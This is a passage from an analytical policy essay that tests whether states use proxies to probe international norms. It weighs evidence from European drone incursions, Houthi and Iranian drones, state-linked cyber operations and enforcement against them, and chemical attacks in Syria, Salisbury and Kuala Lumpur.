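In Europe the problem is reversed, because the flights look much like probes but investigators often could not say who was behind them. The clearest case, which did not involve a proxy, came on the night of 9 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Nobody seriously disputed that the drones were Russian, but there was disagreement about whether Russia had meant to send them into Poland. Poland accused Russia of acting deliberately, Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus suggested that electronic jamming had sent the drones off course.

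Less than two weeks later, the airports at Copenhagen and Oslo closed for several hours after reports of drones. More reports followed from other Danish airports and an air base, then from Munich, Brussels and Belgian military bases. Danish ministers spoke of a hybrid attack by a professional actor, and the prime minister said she could not rule out Russia. Russia denied involvement. The Danish, German and Belgian governments did not publish evidence identifying an operator at the time. Some reported drones in Europe that autumn turned out to be aircraft or other lights in the sky, so the number of real drone flights is also uncertain.

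If Russia or people working for it flew some of these drones, the flights would have many features of a probe. They were cheap and easy to call off, they hurt nobody, and they left governments to decide how to treat a violation of their airspace that fell far short of an armed attack. Most of these features would also suit flights meant to disrupt airports, frighten the public or photograph bases. An operator might also have been testing how quickly the airport could detect a drone, rather than testing a norm.

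The governments' responses might help to distinguish these motives if the operators were known. Denmark banned civilian drone flights for several days around a European summit, Germany moved to give its police more power to shoot drones down, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east after the incident in Poland. An operator testing for reactions would be expected to change where or how it flew in response. But without knowing which flights were real or had the same operator, nobody can tell whether sightings fell because someone backed off or because people stopped looking for drones.

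### The norms at stake

| Conduct | Norm | How settled it was | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying drones to the Houthis | UN arms embargo of 2015 | Binding and explicit | Seizures, expert reports, sanctions |
| Striking Abqaiq | Ban on force between states | Settled | Accusations, US sanctions and troops |
| Attacking merchant ships | Freedom of navigation | Settled | Naval patrols, air strikes |
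| Supplying drones to the RSF | UN arms embargo on Darfur | Binding, but limited to Darfur | Expert reports, accusations |
| Flying drones over European airports | Sovereignty over airspace | Settled, but how forcefully states may respond is less clear | New police powers, air defences |

All of these norms already existed. The embargo on the Houthis was more than a year old when they launched their first drone attack, and it has no end date, as Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. A sponsor could not know whether anyone would enforce it. The drone cases are therefore better evidence of how states treat weakly enforced rules than of how they would treat rules that governments are still writing, such as limits on autonomous weapons.

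The norm on targeted killing is less settled, since governments disagree about when a state may kill a particular person outside a battlefield. But the Houthis stayed well within it in January 2019, when their drone exploded over a military parade at al-Anad air base and killed the Yemeni government's intelligence chief. He was an official of the opposing side, attending a military event during a war. States acting in their own name have gone further, as the United States did in Yemen in 2002 and again when it killed Soleimani.

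### Was Iran probing?

The Houthis used long-range drones against another country before Iran openly did so on a large scale from its own territory. They were attacking Saudi Arabia and the UAE by 2018. Iran first openly launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024, and in the 2026 war it struck several Arab countries in its own name. This order is consistent with Iran having let the Houthis go first, but Iran launched the 2024 attack in response to an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus, and the 2026 attacks after the United States and Israel had begun bombing it. Iran may have learned from the Houthis' experience what to expect, but that does not mean it armed them for that purpose.

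Iran could probably have hit Saudi targets itself, and may have done so at Abqaiq. Inside Yemen it could not have replaced the Houthis without sending forces into a war far from its borders. Most of the early attacks were inside Yemen, so the simplest explanation for why the Houthis carried them out instead of Iran is that Iran's army was not there.

The supply of weapons is the part of the record most likely to reflect Iran's own decisions, and there is little sign that Iran adjusted it. Shipments continued through UN reports, sanctions, seizures and American bombing, and the parts seized in 2025 included new ones. A state testing a norm might also continue if it never met a firm response, but the United States bombed the Houthis, who received the weapons, for much of 2024 and again in 2025. Iran behaved more like a government that had decided to arm an ally despite the embargo. The attacks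 changed in response to events, but the Houthis had their own reasons to change them, and outsiders rarely know whether Iran was consulted.

There is also plenty of evidence that the Houthis were testing weapons. Between 2019 and 2021 they combined drones with missiles in attacks on military camps, and these attacks were three times as lethal as those with drones alone. Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) describes what would be the first known attempt by any armed group to power drones with hydrogen fuel cells, which would let them fly much further. These experiments make it more plausible that the first ten attacks were also trials, as ACLED thinks, although a sponsor could watch the technical and diplomatic results at the same time.

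There is little direct evidence of Iran's intentions, and what exists concerns the Abqaiq attack. In November 2019 Reuters cited unnamed sources with knowledge of the discussions, who said Iranian commanders had met that May to consider how to punish the United States for leaving the nuclear deal and reimposing sanctions. The commanders considered attacking American bases but chose Saudi oil facilities instead, and Iran's supreme leader approved on condition that no civilians or Americans were hit. Iran denied the account. If the account is accurate, the planners already had a view of what would provoke American retaliation and chose a target to avoid it, which is closer to limiting escalation than to probing.

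## The record on cyber operations

If states use proxies to find out whether others will enforce a new norm, the evidence ought to be easier to find in cyber operations than in the drone cases. The rules at stake in the drone cases were older than the attacks, but governments were still writing the rules for cyberspace, including one about proxies, while hackers who worked for some of those governments broke into foreign networks.

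### The rule on proxies

Since 2004, small groups of government experts have met at the UN to discuss what states may do to one another with computers. In 2013 one of these groups, with members from fifteen countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that "States must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts". It added, in weaker terms, that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for unlawful hacking. A group from twenty countries repeated both points in 2015 with minor changes. *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reproduces both texts.

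Both groups put the sentence under international law, presenting it as a duty that states already had rather than as one of the eleven voluntary norms that the 2015 group also drew up. The duty is less strict than it sounds, because a hacker's work normally counts as a state's wrongful act only if the state instructed, directed or effectively controlled it. A government that keeps its distance from the hackers can therefore argue that it has not used a proxy within the meaning of the rule.

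Under the 2015 UN report, states "must not" use proxies, but they need only "seek to ensure" that hackers do not operate from their territory, so a government that tolerates a criminal gang has a stronger defence than one that hires it. Accused governments can also cite the report's statements that an attack's origin in a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country, and that accusations should be substantiated.

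Governments have continued to endorse the rule. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the 2015 report, and another group of experts repeated the sentence on proxies in 2021. A working group open to every UN member met from 2021 to 2025 and reaffirmed all three expert reports by consensus. In the group's final report (UN, 2025), states again recognised that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. The report's sections on norms and international law do not repeat the sentence on proxies and include it only by reference to the earlier expert reports.

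### Where the UN talks stand

The working group finished in July 2025 with a final report that RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes as "significantly watered down". It also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), state proxies were among the main concerns at that session. Delegations, including the EU's members and Britain, said it was becoming harder to tell state operations from those of criminals and "hacktivists", hackers who present themselves as political activists. Two smaller groups on protecting critical infrastructure are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

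The main dispute is still whether the existing rules are enough. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found that no government had openly opposed the eleven voluntary norms, but that a few, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, wanted new or legally binding rules. Russia made the same case at the July session, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. Most governments have not said in detail how they think existing law applies. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 that had published a position.

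States also disagree about what an accuser must prove. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, Russia and Iran argued in the working group that nobody should hold a state responsible without technical evidence. Australia, Denmark and France replied that no law obliges a government to publish its evidence. Cuba and Nicaragua proposed an international body to handle attribution. Russia and Iran would benefit from a high standard of proof because other governments often accuse them of sponsoring hackers, while it would suit their opponents to keep their own intelligence secret.

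A government could learn a good deal from these meetings about whether others would enforce the rule on proxies, without carrying out a cyber operation to test it. States had not agreed on what evidence an accusation needs or on any penalty. An operation could additionally show only how governments would respond in practice, whatever they said in New York.

### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

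Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) divides the relationships between states and hackers into three types, according to how closely the state is involved.

In delegation, the state gives a hacker or a company a task and supervises the work. The Chinese contractor i-Soon is unusually well documented because someone posted more than 500 of its internal files online in February 2024, including contracts with Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. It alleged that the company had billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Agencies ordered some of these jobs, but in others the company stole data on its own initiative and then looked for an official buyer. Even a paid contractor may therefore choose a target that its sponsor never considered.

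Under orchestration, the state supports hackers who broadly share its aims but leaves them more freedom. Maurer's main examples come from Iran. According to American charges, employees of two private Iranian companies repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of more than forty American firms, mostly banks, between 2011 and 2013. The companies did work for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

In Maurer's sense, a state sanctions hackers when it knows about them and could act against them but chooses not to. The standard case is Estonia in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers for about three weeks. Instructions for taking part circulated on Russian-language forums. Russia denied involvement and refused to help with the investigation. Estonia convicted one person, a local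 student, who paid a fine.

The response from abroad was mild. NATO set up a research centre on cyber defence in Tallinn, and nobody punished Russia. Nobody has shown that the Russian government organised the attacks on Estonia, and people angry about a statue could have been interested in NATO's reaction without having a sponsor. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of a Russian test, although they can look like one because similar attacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia the following year.

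One operation can involve more than one of these relationships. In March 2017 the United States charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and paying two criminals to break into email accounts, mostly at Yahoo. The conspirators had stolen data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was on the FBI's list of most wanted hackers and had escaped to Russia after an arrest in Europe. According to the charges, the FSB officers worked for the FBI's point of contact on cybercrime in Moscow, and they gave Belan work instead of arresting him. Belan also used the access to Yahoo for private profit, searching users' emails for gift card and credit card numbers.

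The theft of emails in this operation may not have been an internationally wrongful act, because international law does not clearly forbid states to spy on one another. The same doubt applies to i-Soon's work. The timing of the earlier operation still suggests contempt for the UN's rule on proxies, or perhaps a test of it, since it began in early 2014, only months after a Russian expert had joined in the UN's statement. Both cases show in detail how states use hackers, but an agency that wanted to read foreign emails had reason enough to pay for them, whether or not it also meant to test the rule.

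### Who attacked critical infrastructure first

The norm protecting critical infrastructure is a better test, because damage to a power grid or water supply is much closer to what the norms are meant to prevent. Under this voluntary norm from 2015, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by conducting or knowingly supporting cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. If states tested this norm through proxies, we would expect proxies to have attacked infrastructure before the states' own services did, or at least before those services did anything worse.

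| Date | Attack | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Disruption of Estonian banks and government websites | Volunteers; Russian state role unproven |
| By 2010 | Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges | US and Israeli services, by most accounts |
| 2011–13 | Disruption of American banks' websites | Iranian contractors, according to US charges |
| July 2015 | *UN experts publish the norm* | |
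| December 2015 and 2016 | Power cuts in Ukraine | Russian military intelligence, according to US charges |
| May 2021 | Shutdown of a US fuel pipeline | Criminals based in Russia |
| November 2023 | Tampering with equipment at water utilities | Iranian officers posing as hacktivists, according to the US |
| 2024 | Tampering with US water systems | A group that Russian military intelligence founded and funded, according to US prosecutors |

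Volunteers and contractors attacked banks early, but they only made websites temporarily unavailable. State services were the first to cause physical damage and to cut off electricity. Later attacks by proxies, or by officers posing as proxies, were mostly cruder and less harmful than those Russia's own service had already carried out in Ukraine.

The first Ukrainian power cut happened on 23 December 2015, the same day that the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report. It left about 230,000 customers without electricity for a few hours. The attackers had started breaking into the power companies' networks that spring, before the experts published the norm, so the operation was not planned as a reaction to it and the shared date is probably a coincidence.

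It still resembled a probe in that the damage was small and reversible, nobody claimed responsibility, and foreign governments imposed no penalty on Russia for it at the time. A year later, another attack cut power in part of Kyiv for about an hour. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware, which also came from Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions the following month. It did not charge six Russian officers over these attacks, including both power cuts, until October 2020.

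Russia may have become bolder because the first attack on Ukraine's power grid went unpunished. But even without that, it had reason to attack Ukraine's infrastructure, because the two countries had been at war since 2014. Russia may also have wanted to improve its tools, and the software in the second grid attack was more automated. NotPetya did much of its damage outside Ukraine, which Russia may not have intended.

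None of these operations needed a proxy, because the method already made them easy to deny, and the state could keep its own trained officers in charge. The same is true of Stuxnet, which neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to. If a state expects a slow and mild response to its own hackers, it gains less from the milder penalty a proxy might attract, and the proxy may still disobey.

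A state can also invent a proxy. In November 2023 a group calling itself the CyberAv3ngers took over Israeli-made control devices at water utilities, including one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and left anti-Israeli messages on them. The Aliquippa utility switched to manual operation and kept the water running, but a small supply scheme in western Ireland went without water for two days. Within a week the United States and Israel linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In February 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on six officials of the Guards' cyber command. The hacktivist identity protected Iran from blame only briefly, but it may have made it easier for the United States to treat the attack as minor.

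### What indictments, sanctions and takedowns achieved

Russia is the best case for studying enforcement against cyber proxies, because Ukraine's allies have tried almost everything short of force since 2022. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, a Chatham House study (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), assesses the results, mainly for 2022 to 2024. The proxies range from hackers commissioned by the intelligence services to pro-Russian hacktivists who mostly direct themselves, with private contractors and criminals tolerated by the state in between. They also include companies that knowingly rent servers to all these groups.

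The best-known takedown was of LockBit, a criminal group that rented out ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In February 2024 police from more than ten countries seized its servers and exposed its internal data. LockBit had a new website running within days. However, Hakmeh and colleagues think the operation did lasting harm, because the criminals who had rented the software no longer trusted the group, and its activity fell sharply. How fast a group returns is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because a website is easier to rebuild than a reputation for keeping customers out of prison.

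Volunteers are harder to deter in this way because they don't depend on a brand. US prosecutors counted more than 1,500 attacks by the hacktivist group NoName057(16) between March 2022 and June 2025. In July 2025 an international operation disabled over 100 of its servers, and Germany and Spain issued seven arrest warrants. The authorities also warned supporters directly that they could face prosecution. Officials believe some of the less committed supporters gave up, but nobody has verified how many. Similar attacks on NATO countries continued, and new groups kept appearing.

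Indictments have produced few trials. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a Russian hacker who stays at home risks little. Amin Stigal, whom the United States charged in 2024 with helping Russian military intelligence attack Ukrainian government systems, remains at large. The risk is greater for hackers who travel or are not Russian. Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian, is in American custody on charges of working with NoName057(16) and CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, the group accused of tampering with American water systems. Prosecutors say that group's attacks caused large water spills and an ammonia leak at a meat plant. Dubranova has pleaded not guilty.

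Sanctions were aimed closer to the sponsor. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned 18 officers and three units of Russian military intelligence. Such measures may have little effect on officers with few assets in the West, and Hakmeh and colleagues suspect that they are useful mainly as a signal. The EU has used its cyber sanctions sparingly, partly because its members must agree unanimously. A sponsor therefore could not tell whether the EU's restraint reflected general weakness or one reluctant member.

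The study's most important finding is that no public evidence shows all these measures together changed Russia's reliance on cyber proxies. Perhaps Russia noticed the consequences and found them acceptable because they fell mostly on the hackers. The lack of visible change would fit a sponsor that had tested the response and decided to continue, but it would fit equally well a government at war that would have accepted much harsher consequences, or one that never studied the question. Russia was also already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine during this period, so penalties for hacking could add little.

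### Whether proxies still pay

Justin Key Canfil's *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) argues that states may no longer benefit from using proxies in cyberspace. He disputes the usual explanation, that sponsors gain because victims cannot connect them to the attack. This advantage shrinks as investigators get better at identifying hackers, and it disappears if victims blame a sponsor without proof that it gave the order. The water utility attacks support his argument because the sponsor's cover lasted about a week. The American charges against named Russian and Chinese officials also support it.

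Russia's continued use of proxies seems to count against this view. Hakmeh and colleagues infer that the benefits to Russia outweigh the drawbacks. Both positions can be true if the benefits come from something other than deniability. Criminals and contractors provide skills and staff that the intelligence services may lack, and volunteers work unpaid. A government may also keep using proxies out of habit, or because it has not yet adjusted to better attribution.

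A state testing a norm through a proxy would mind losing secrecy less than most states, because it needs the target to suspect its involvement. It would care more about whether a suspected sponsor still gets a milder response, as Iran did from the cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment.

William Akoto's *Accountability and Cyber Conflict* (2022) uses statistics to examine whether institutions that hold leaders to account constrain their use of cyber proxies. A leader who fears an investigation by parliament or the press might avoid hackers who could cause a scandal, or might prefer them because they leave fewer official traces. Either way, the leader is worried about critics at home, whereas the probing hypothesis is about governments abroad.

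Comparisons between countries can suggest which governments are likely to use proxies, but they are less useful for explaining a particular attack. Russia's political institutions, for example, did not change between an attack in one month and a pause in the next. Like the crisis data, records of cyber proxies leave out unidentified sponsors, and countries with poor security or powerful enemies may be more likely to get caught. A researcher could test for probing more directly by recording how victims responded to each operation and whether the sponsor's next operation was larger, smaller or aimed elsewhere.

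### How the cases fit the signs of probing

The order of events mostly doesn't fit the idea that states use proxies to probe norms. On critical infrastructure, states' own services carried out the most serious kinds of attack before proxies did. Even where proxies acted first, it is hard to show that the sponsor openly followed, because governments rarely admit to cyberattacks. It is more useful to compare the proxies' attacks with what the sponsor's own hackers were doing in secret. On that comparison, Russia had little left to learn from the amateurs who tampered with water tanks in 2024.

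Russia and Iran could have carried out many of the proxy attacks themselves, since disabling a website takes little skill. This is weaker evidence than it would be for drones, because state hackers are scarce and an agency may prefer to leave simple attacks to volunteers. In the Yahoo case, the criminals also seem to have been useful for their skills.

Many of the cases fall close to the limit of what a norm allows. A government that tolerates criminals breaks, at most, the weaker half of the UN experts' statement, and attacks that block a bank's website for an afternoon may not count as damage to critical infrastructure. Both kinds of behavior suit a state that wants to avoid trouble, whether or not it is also testing the norm.

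There is one good example of a government changing its treatment of hackers after a firm response. In May 2021 a ransomware gang based in Russia forced the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut it for several days. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. In June Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits, and in July he warned that the United States would act if Russia did not. In January 2022 the FSB arrested fourteen suspected members of another gang, REvil, and said it had done so at America's request. Cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

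This shows that Russia could act against its criminals when it wanted to, but not that it had let them attack the pipeline to see what would happen, because criminals looking for a ransom had probably chosen the target themselves. The arrests may have been an offer in the negotiations over Ukraine that winter, in which case their timing had little to do with the norm. NoName057(16) also adjusted to events, but it timed its attacks to announcements of sanctions on Russia or military aid to Ukraine, as a group would if it wanted to punish those decisions. A group that wanted to measure enforcement would have paid more attention to what happened after its own attacks.

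Because of leaks and detailed indictments, more documents are available on cyber operations than on drone attacks. The documents from i-Soon and the Yahoo case concern prices, passwords and which inboxes to open. Published accounts of them describe no plan to study how foreign governments would react. If such a plan exists, it is more likely to be in the records of the ministries and intelligence services that gave the orders than in a contractor's files, and those records have not leaked.

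## The record on chemical weapons, and the three compared

The ban on chemical weapons is much older and clearer than the rules for cyberspace. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids its 193 members to make, keep or transfer them. It has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government that breaks this norm already knows what is forbidden, so it could mainly learn whether anyone will enforce the norm.

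The Convention also makes proxies less useful. Members must never transfer chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, or help anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A government that gave a nerve agent to a militia would therefore break the Convention even if it had no control over what the militia did next. It would also have to trust the militia not to lose the weapon, sell it or use it at the wrong moment. Perhaps for these reasons, states that used chemical weapons in recent years have mostly relied on their own forces and operatives, and then denied the attacks.

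### Syria's attacks and the responses to them

In July 2012, during the second year of Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government acknowledged that it had chemical weapons and said it would use them only against foreign attackers. The next month President Obama said that Syria would cross a "red line" if it moved or used "a whole bunch" of them. He did not say how much that was or how he would respond. In George and Smoke's terms, this was an ambiguous commitment, which may invite a limited probe.

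In June 2013 American officials concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, in several small attacks that killed an estimated 100 to 150 people. In response, the United States promised the rebels military support. On 21 August a far larger sarin attack in Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people (1,429 by the American count). UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

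Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council both required this, in decisions that the OPCW (2026) still cites as the legal basis for its work in Syria. Syria joined the Convention, and by the middle of 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

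By then Syrian forces were attacking with chlorine. The 2013 deal had not removed it, because it is a common industrial chemical that countries may keep for peaceful purposes. Using chlorine as a weapon breaks the Convention just as using sarin does, but chlorine is usually much less deadly, and a government can easily explain why it has some. Obama distinguished the two in 2015, when he said that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, but that using it as one could be prohibited.

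UN and OPCW investigators have attributed ten attacks to Assad's forces. Western governments counted nine in 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Western Countries Pledge to 'Hold Accountable' Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*, and the OPCW has since attributed a tenth, at Kafr Zeita.

| Place and date of attack | Chemical | Year of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | 2016 |
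| Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | 2016 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | 2026 |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | 2020 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | 2017 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | 2023 |

The full number of chemical attacks is probably much higher. In 2019 Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 336 in the war. They attributed about 98% to the government and dated about 90% to the period after Ghouta. The 2013 deal therefore seems to have reduced the scale of the attacks but not their number. At Kafr Zeita, for example, chlorine injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more, but killed nobody.

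The deal also did not fully disarm Syria, since its forces used sarin again in 2017. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations remain open and more than 100 locations may have been part of its chemical programme.

The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that it said the attack had come from. In April 2018, an attack on Douma killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Within a week, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to the chemical programme. Investigators have not attributed any later attack to Assad's forces. But the OPCW is still examining 16 reported incidents and has asked Syria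 for information about one in May 2019.

### How the OPCW gained the power to name attackers

For its first two decades, the OPCW could investigate whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In 2015 the Security Council gave the job of identifying the attackers to a joint UN and OPCW team, which blamed Assad's forces for four of the ten attacks in the table. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the autumn of 2017, and the team closed a few weeks after blaming Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

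No country has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018, less than four months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, Britain persuaded the members to hold a special conference. They voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds* reports that Russia and Syria opposed the new team set up to do this.

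The team looks for any person, group or government directly or indirectly involved in an attack, so it could in principle name a sponsor as well as a proxy. It applies a standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, which is lower than the standard a criminal court uses. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict anyone or make a final ruling that a state broke the Convention. In its report on Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) separates such findings of fact from legal findings, which it leaves to its member states and to courts.

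The work is slow. The team spent almost two years on Kafr Zeita, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and published its conclusions more than nine years after the attack. It looked for evidence that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government and found none. Assad's government never cooperated with the team, but the authorities that replaced him in December 2024 gave it access to the country and to documents.

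In one of its five reports, the team blamed Islamic State in 2024 for a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea in September 2015. The earlier joint team had blamed the group for two other attacks. No state sponsored Islamic State, so its attacks are not evidence about whether sponsors probe norms. But the findings against it make the findings against Assad's forces more credible, since the investigators evidently did not blame the government for every attack.

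After the first report, in April 2020, Western countries pressed the Executive Council to condemn Syria, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. French judges have issued arrest warrants for Assad, but he is unlikely to stand trial while he remains in Russia.

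These penalties harmed Syria far less than the missile strikes, which came long before the official findings. A government watching for consequences in 2017 and 2018 would have learned more from the US response, which came within a week, than from the OPCW's, which took years.

### Was Assad's government probing?

The sequence of events in Syria fits probing better than most of the drone and cyber records do, because Syria seems to have retreated when the response was firm and continued when it was weak. Small attacks before Ghouta brought only a promise of help for the rebels, and the much larger attack at Ghouta followed. When the United States threatened force in 2013, Syria gave up its declared stockpile and turned to chlorine, which was easier to explain. It is not known to have used sarin again after the missile strike of April 2017, but it went on using chlorine until another strike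 followed a chlorine attack.

Military need can also explain much of this. The attack on Kafr Zeita came during an offensive to stop the rebels advancing on the city of Hama, and the attack on Douma came near the end of a long siege, just before the town fell to the government. Schneider and Lütkefend see the chemical attacks as part of a wider strategy of punishing everyone who lived in rebel areas. But military need does not explain well why the attacks largely stopped. Syria fought two big offensives in the north-west in 2019 and 2020, and if chemical weapons had been useful in earlier offensives, they should have been useful in these. The strikes of 2018 probably had some effect.

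A state can respond to punishment even if it did not act to test whether punishment would come. The return to sarin in 2017 illustrates the difference. The sarin attacks on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March, together with a chlorine attack between them, affected only about 100 people. The much deadlier attack on Khan Shaykhun followed on 4 April, five days after the second sarin attack. That left other governments very little time to notice the attacks on Ltamenah, let alone agree on a response, even though the sequence looks like a small test before a large attack. American officials said on 30 March that removing Assad was no longer a priority, which may have encouraged him, but his forces had already used sarin on 24 March.

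The number of chlorine attacks is another problem for the hypothesis. If Schneider and Lütkefend's figures are roughly right, Syria carried out about 300 chemical attacks after Ghouta. Assad's government might have learned from the first few that chlorine would not provoke missile strikes. After that it had little left to learn, and was more probably using a method it believed to be safe. Probing may explain the small attacks before Ghouta and the first uses of chlorine, while a wish to limit escalation explains most of the rest. Even the early attacks could have been attempts to win particular battles.

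None of this depended on proxies. The Times of Israel's *Watchdog Syria responsible for 2017 chemical attacks* reports that Santiago Oñate-Laborde, the head of the OPCW's investigators, said the attacks on Ltamenah would have required orders from Syria's military command. Syria had loyal militias that it could have used and blamed. Instead, it relied on flat denial, accusations that the rebels had staged the attacks and, for most of the war, a chemical with ordinary uses.

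Russia supported Syria with air power and vetoes, so one might argue that Syria was itself a Russian proxy. When the OPCW investigated the Douma attack, it received credible information that Russian forces were sharing a base with the Syrian unit it held responsible. If Russia knowingly helped with the attack, it could be legally complicit under Article 16. But sharing a base does not prove that Russia helped, let alone that it ordered the attack to see how the West would react.

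Better evidence about Assad's motives may emerge. In January 2026 the new Syrian authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, which its experts are analysing. Papers from a weapons programme are more likely to contain lists of stocks and sites than a president's reasons for approving an attack, but they are still much closer to the decisions than any evidence available on Iran's drones or Russia's hackers.

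Physical evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. When OPCW staff went to a military base near Aleppo that month to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone. The officials later said the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Syria has promised to investigate.

### Kim Jong-nam and Sergei Skripal

The clearest use of outsiders in a chemical attack took place at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. Two women, one Indonesian and one Vietnamese, poisoned Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX, and he died soon afterwards. The women said men had hired them for what they thought was a television prank. Malaysian police identified several North Korean suspects, four of whom had left the country on the day of the killing. North Korea denied responsibility.

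If the women were telling the truth, they were proxies only in a loose sense, because they did not know whom they were working for or what they were doing. If the men who hired them were North Korean agents, the men's instructions would be enough to make the killing North Korea's act under Article 8, whatever the women knew.

The women suffered most of the consequences. They spent about two years in custody on murder charges before Malaysia released them. Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador, but North Korea then stopped Malaysians from leaving the country. Malaysia let three wanted North Koreans go home in return for nine of its citizens. A year later, the United States imposed sanctions over the killing on North Korea, which was already under many others.

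Motives other than testing the norm could explain this attack. Kim Jong-nam was a possible rival to his half-brother, and North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might have chosen a nerve agent to frighten other exiles. There is also no series of North Korean attacks that would show whether it adjusted to the response.

Russia used its own officers in Salisbury. In March 2018 they used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a British woman with no connection to them, died that July after coming into contact with the discarded poison. Britain charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement and, according to the OPCW, sent members another note on the case in February 2026.

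Britain and more than 20 other countries expelled about 150 Russian officials within weeks. The response may have surprised Russia, since Britain had at first expelled only four diplomats after another former officer, Alexander Litvinenko, was killed in London in 2006. The twelve years between the attacks make it less likely that Russia was testing the response in 2006 and, finding it weak, tried again with a more clearly forbidden weapon.

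The British public inquiry into Sturgess's death concluded in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. It also found that the attack was more than revenge and amounted to a public statement that Russia would act decisively in its own interests. A state can use the same attack to send a message and to test how other states respond, but evidence that Russia meant to send a message does not show that it was also testing their response.

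### The latest findings on Navalny, Ukraine and Sudan

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. Two years later, the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026) said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs, and that poisoning was therefore highly likely to have caused his death. The five governments blamed Russia because Navalny died in its custody, which gave it the means, motive and opportunity. Their laboratory tests alone could not have identified the poisoner. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that Russian officials dismissed the finding as "necro-propaganda".

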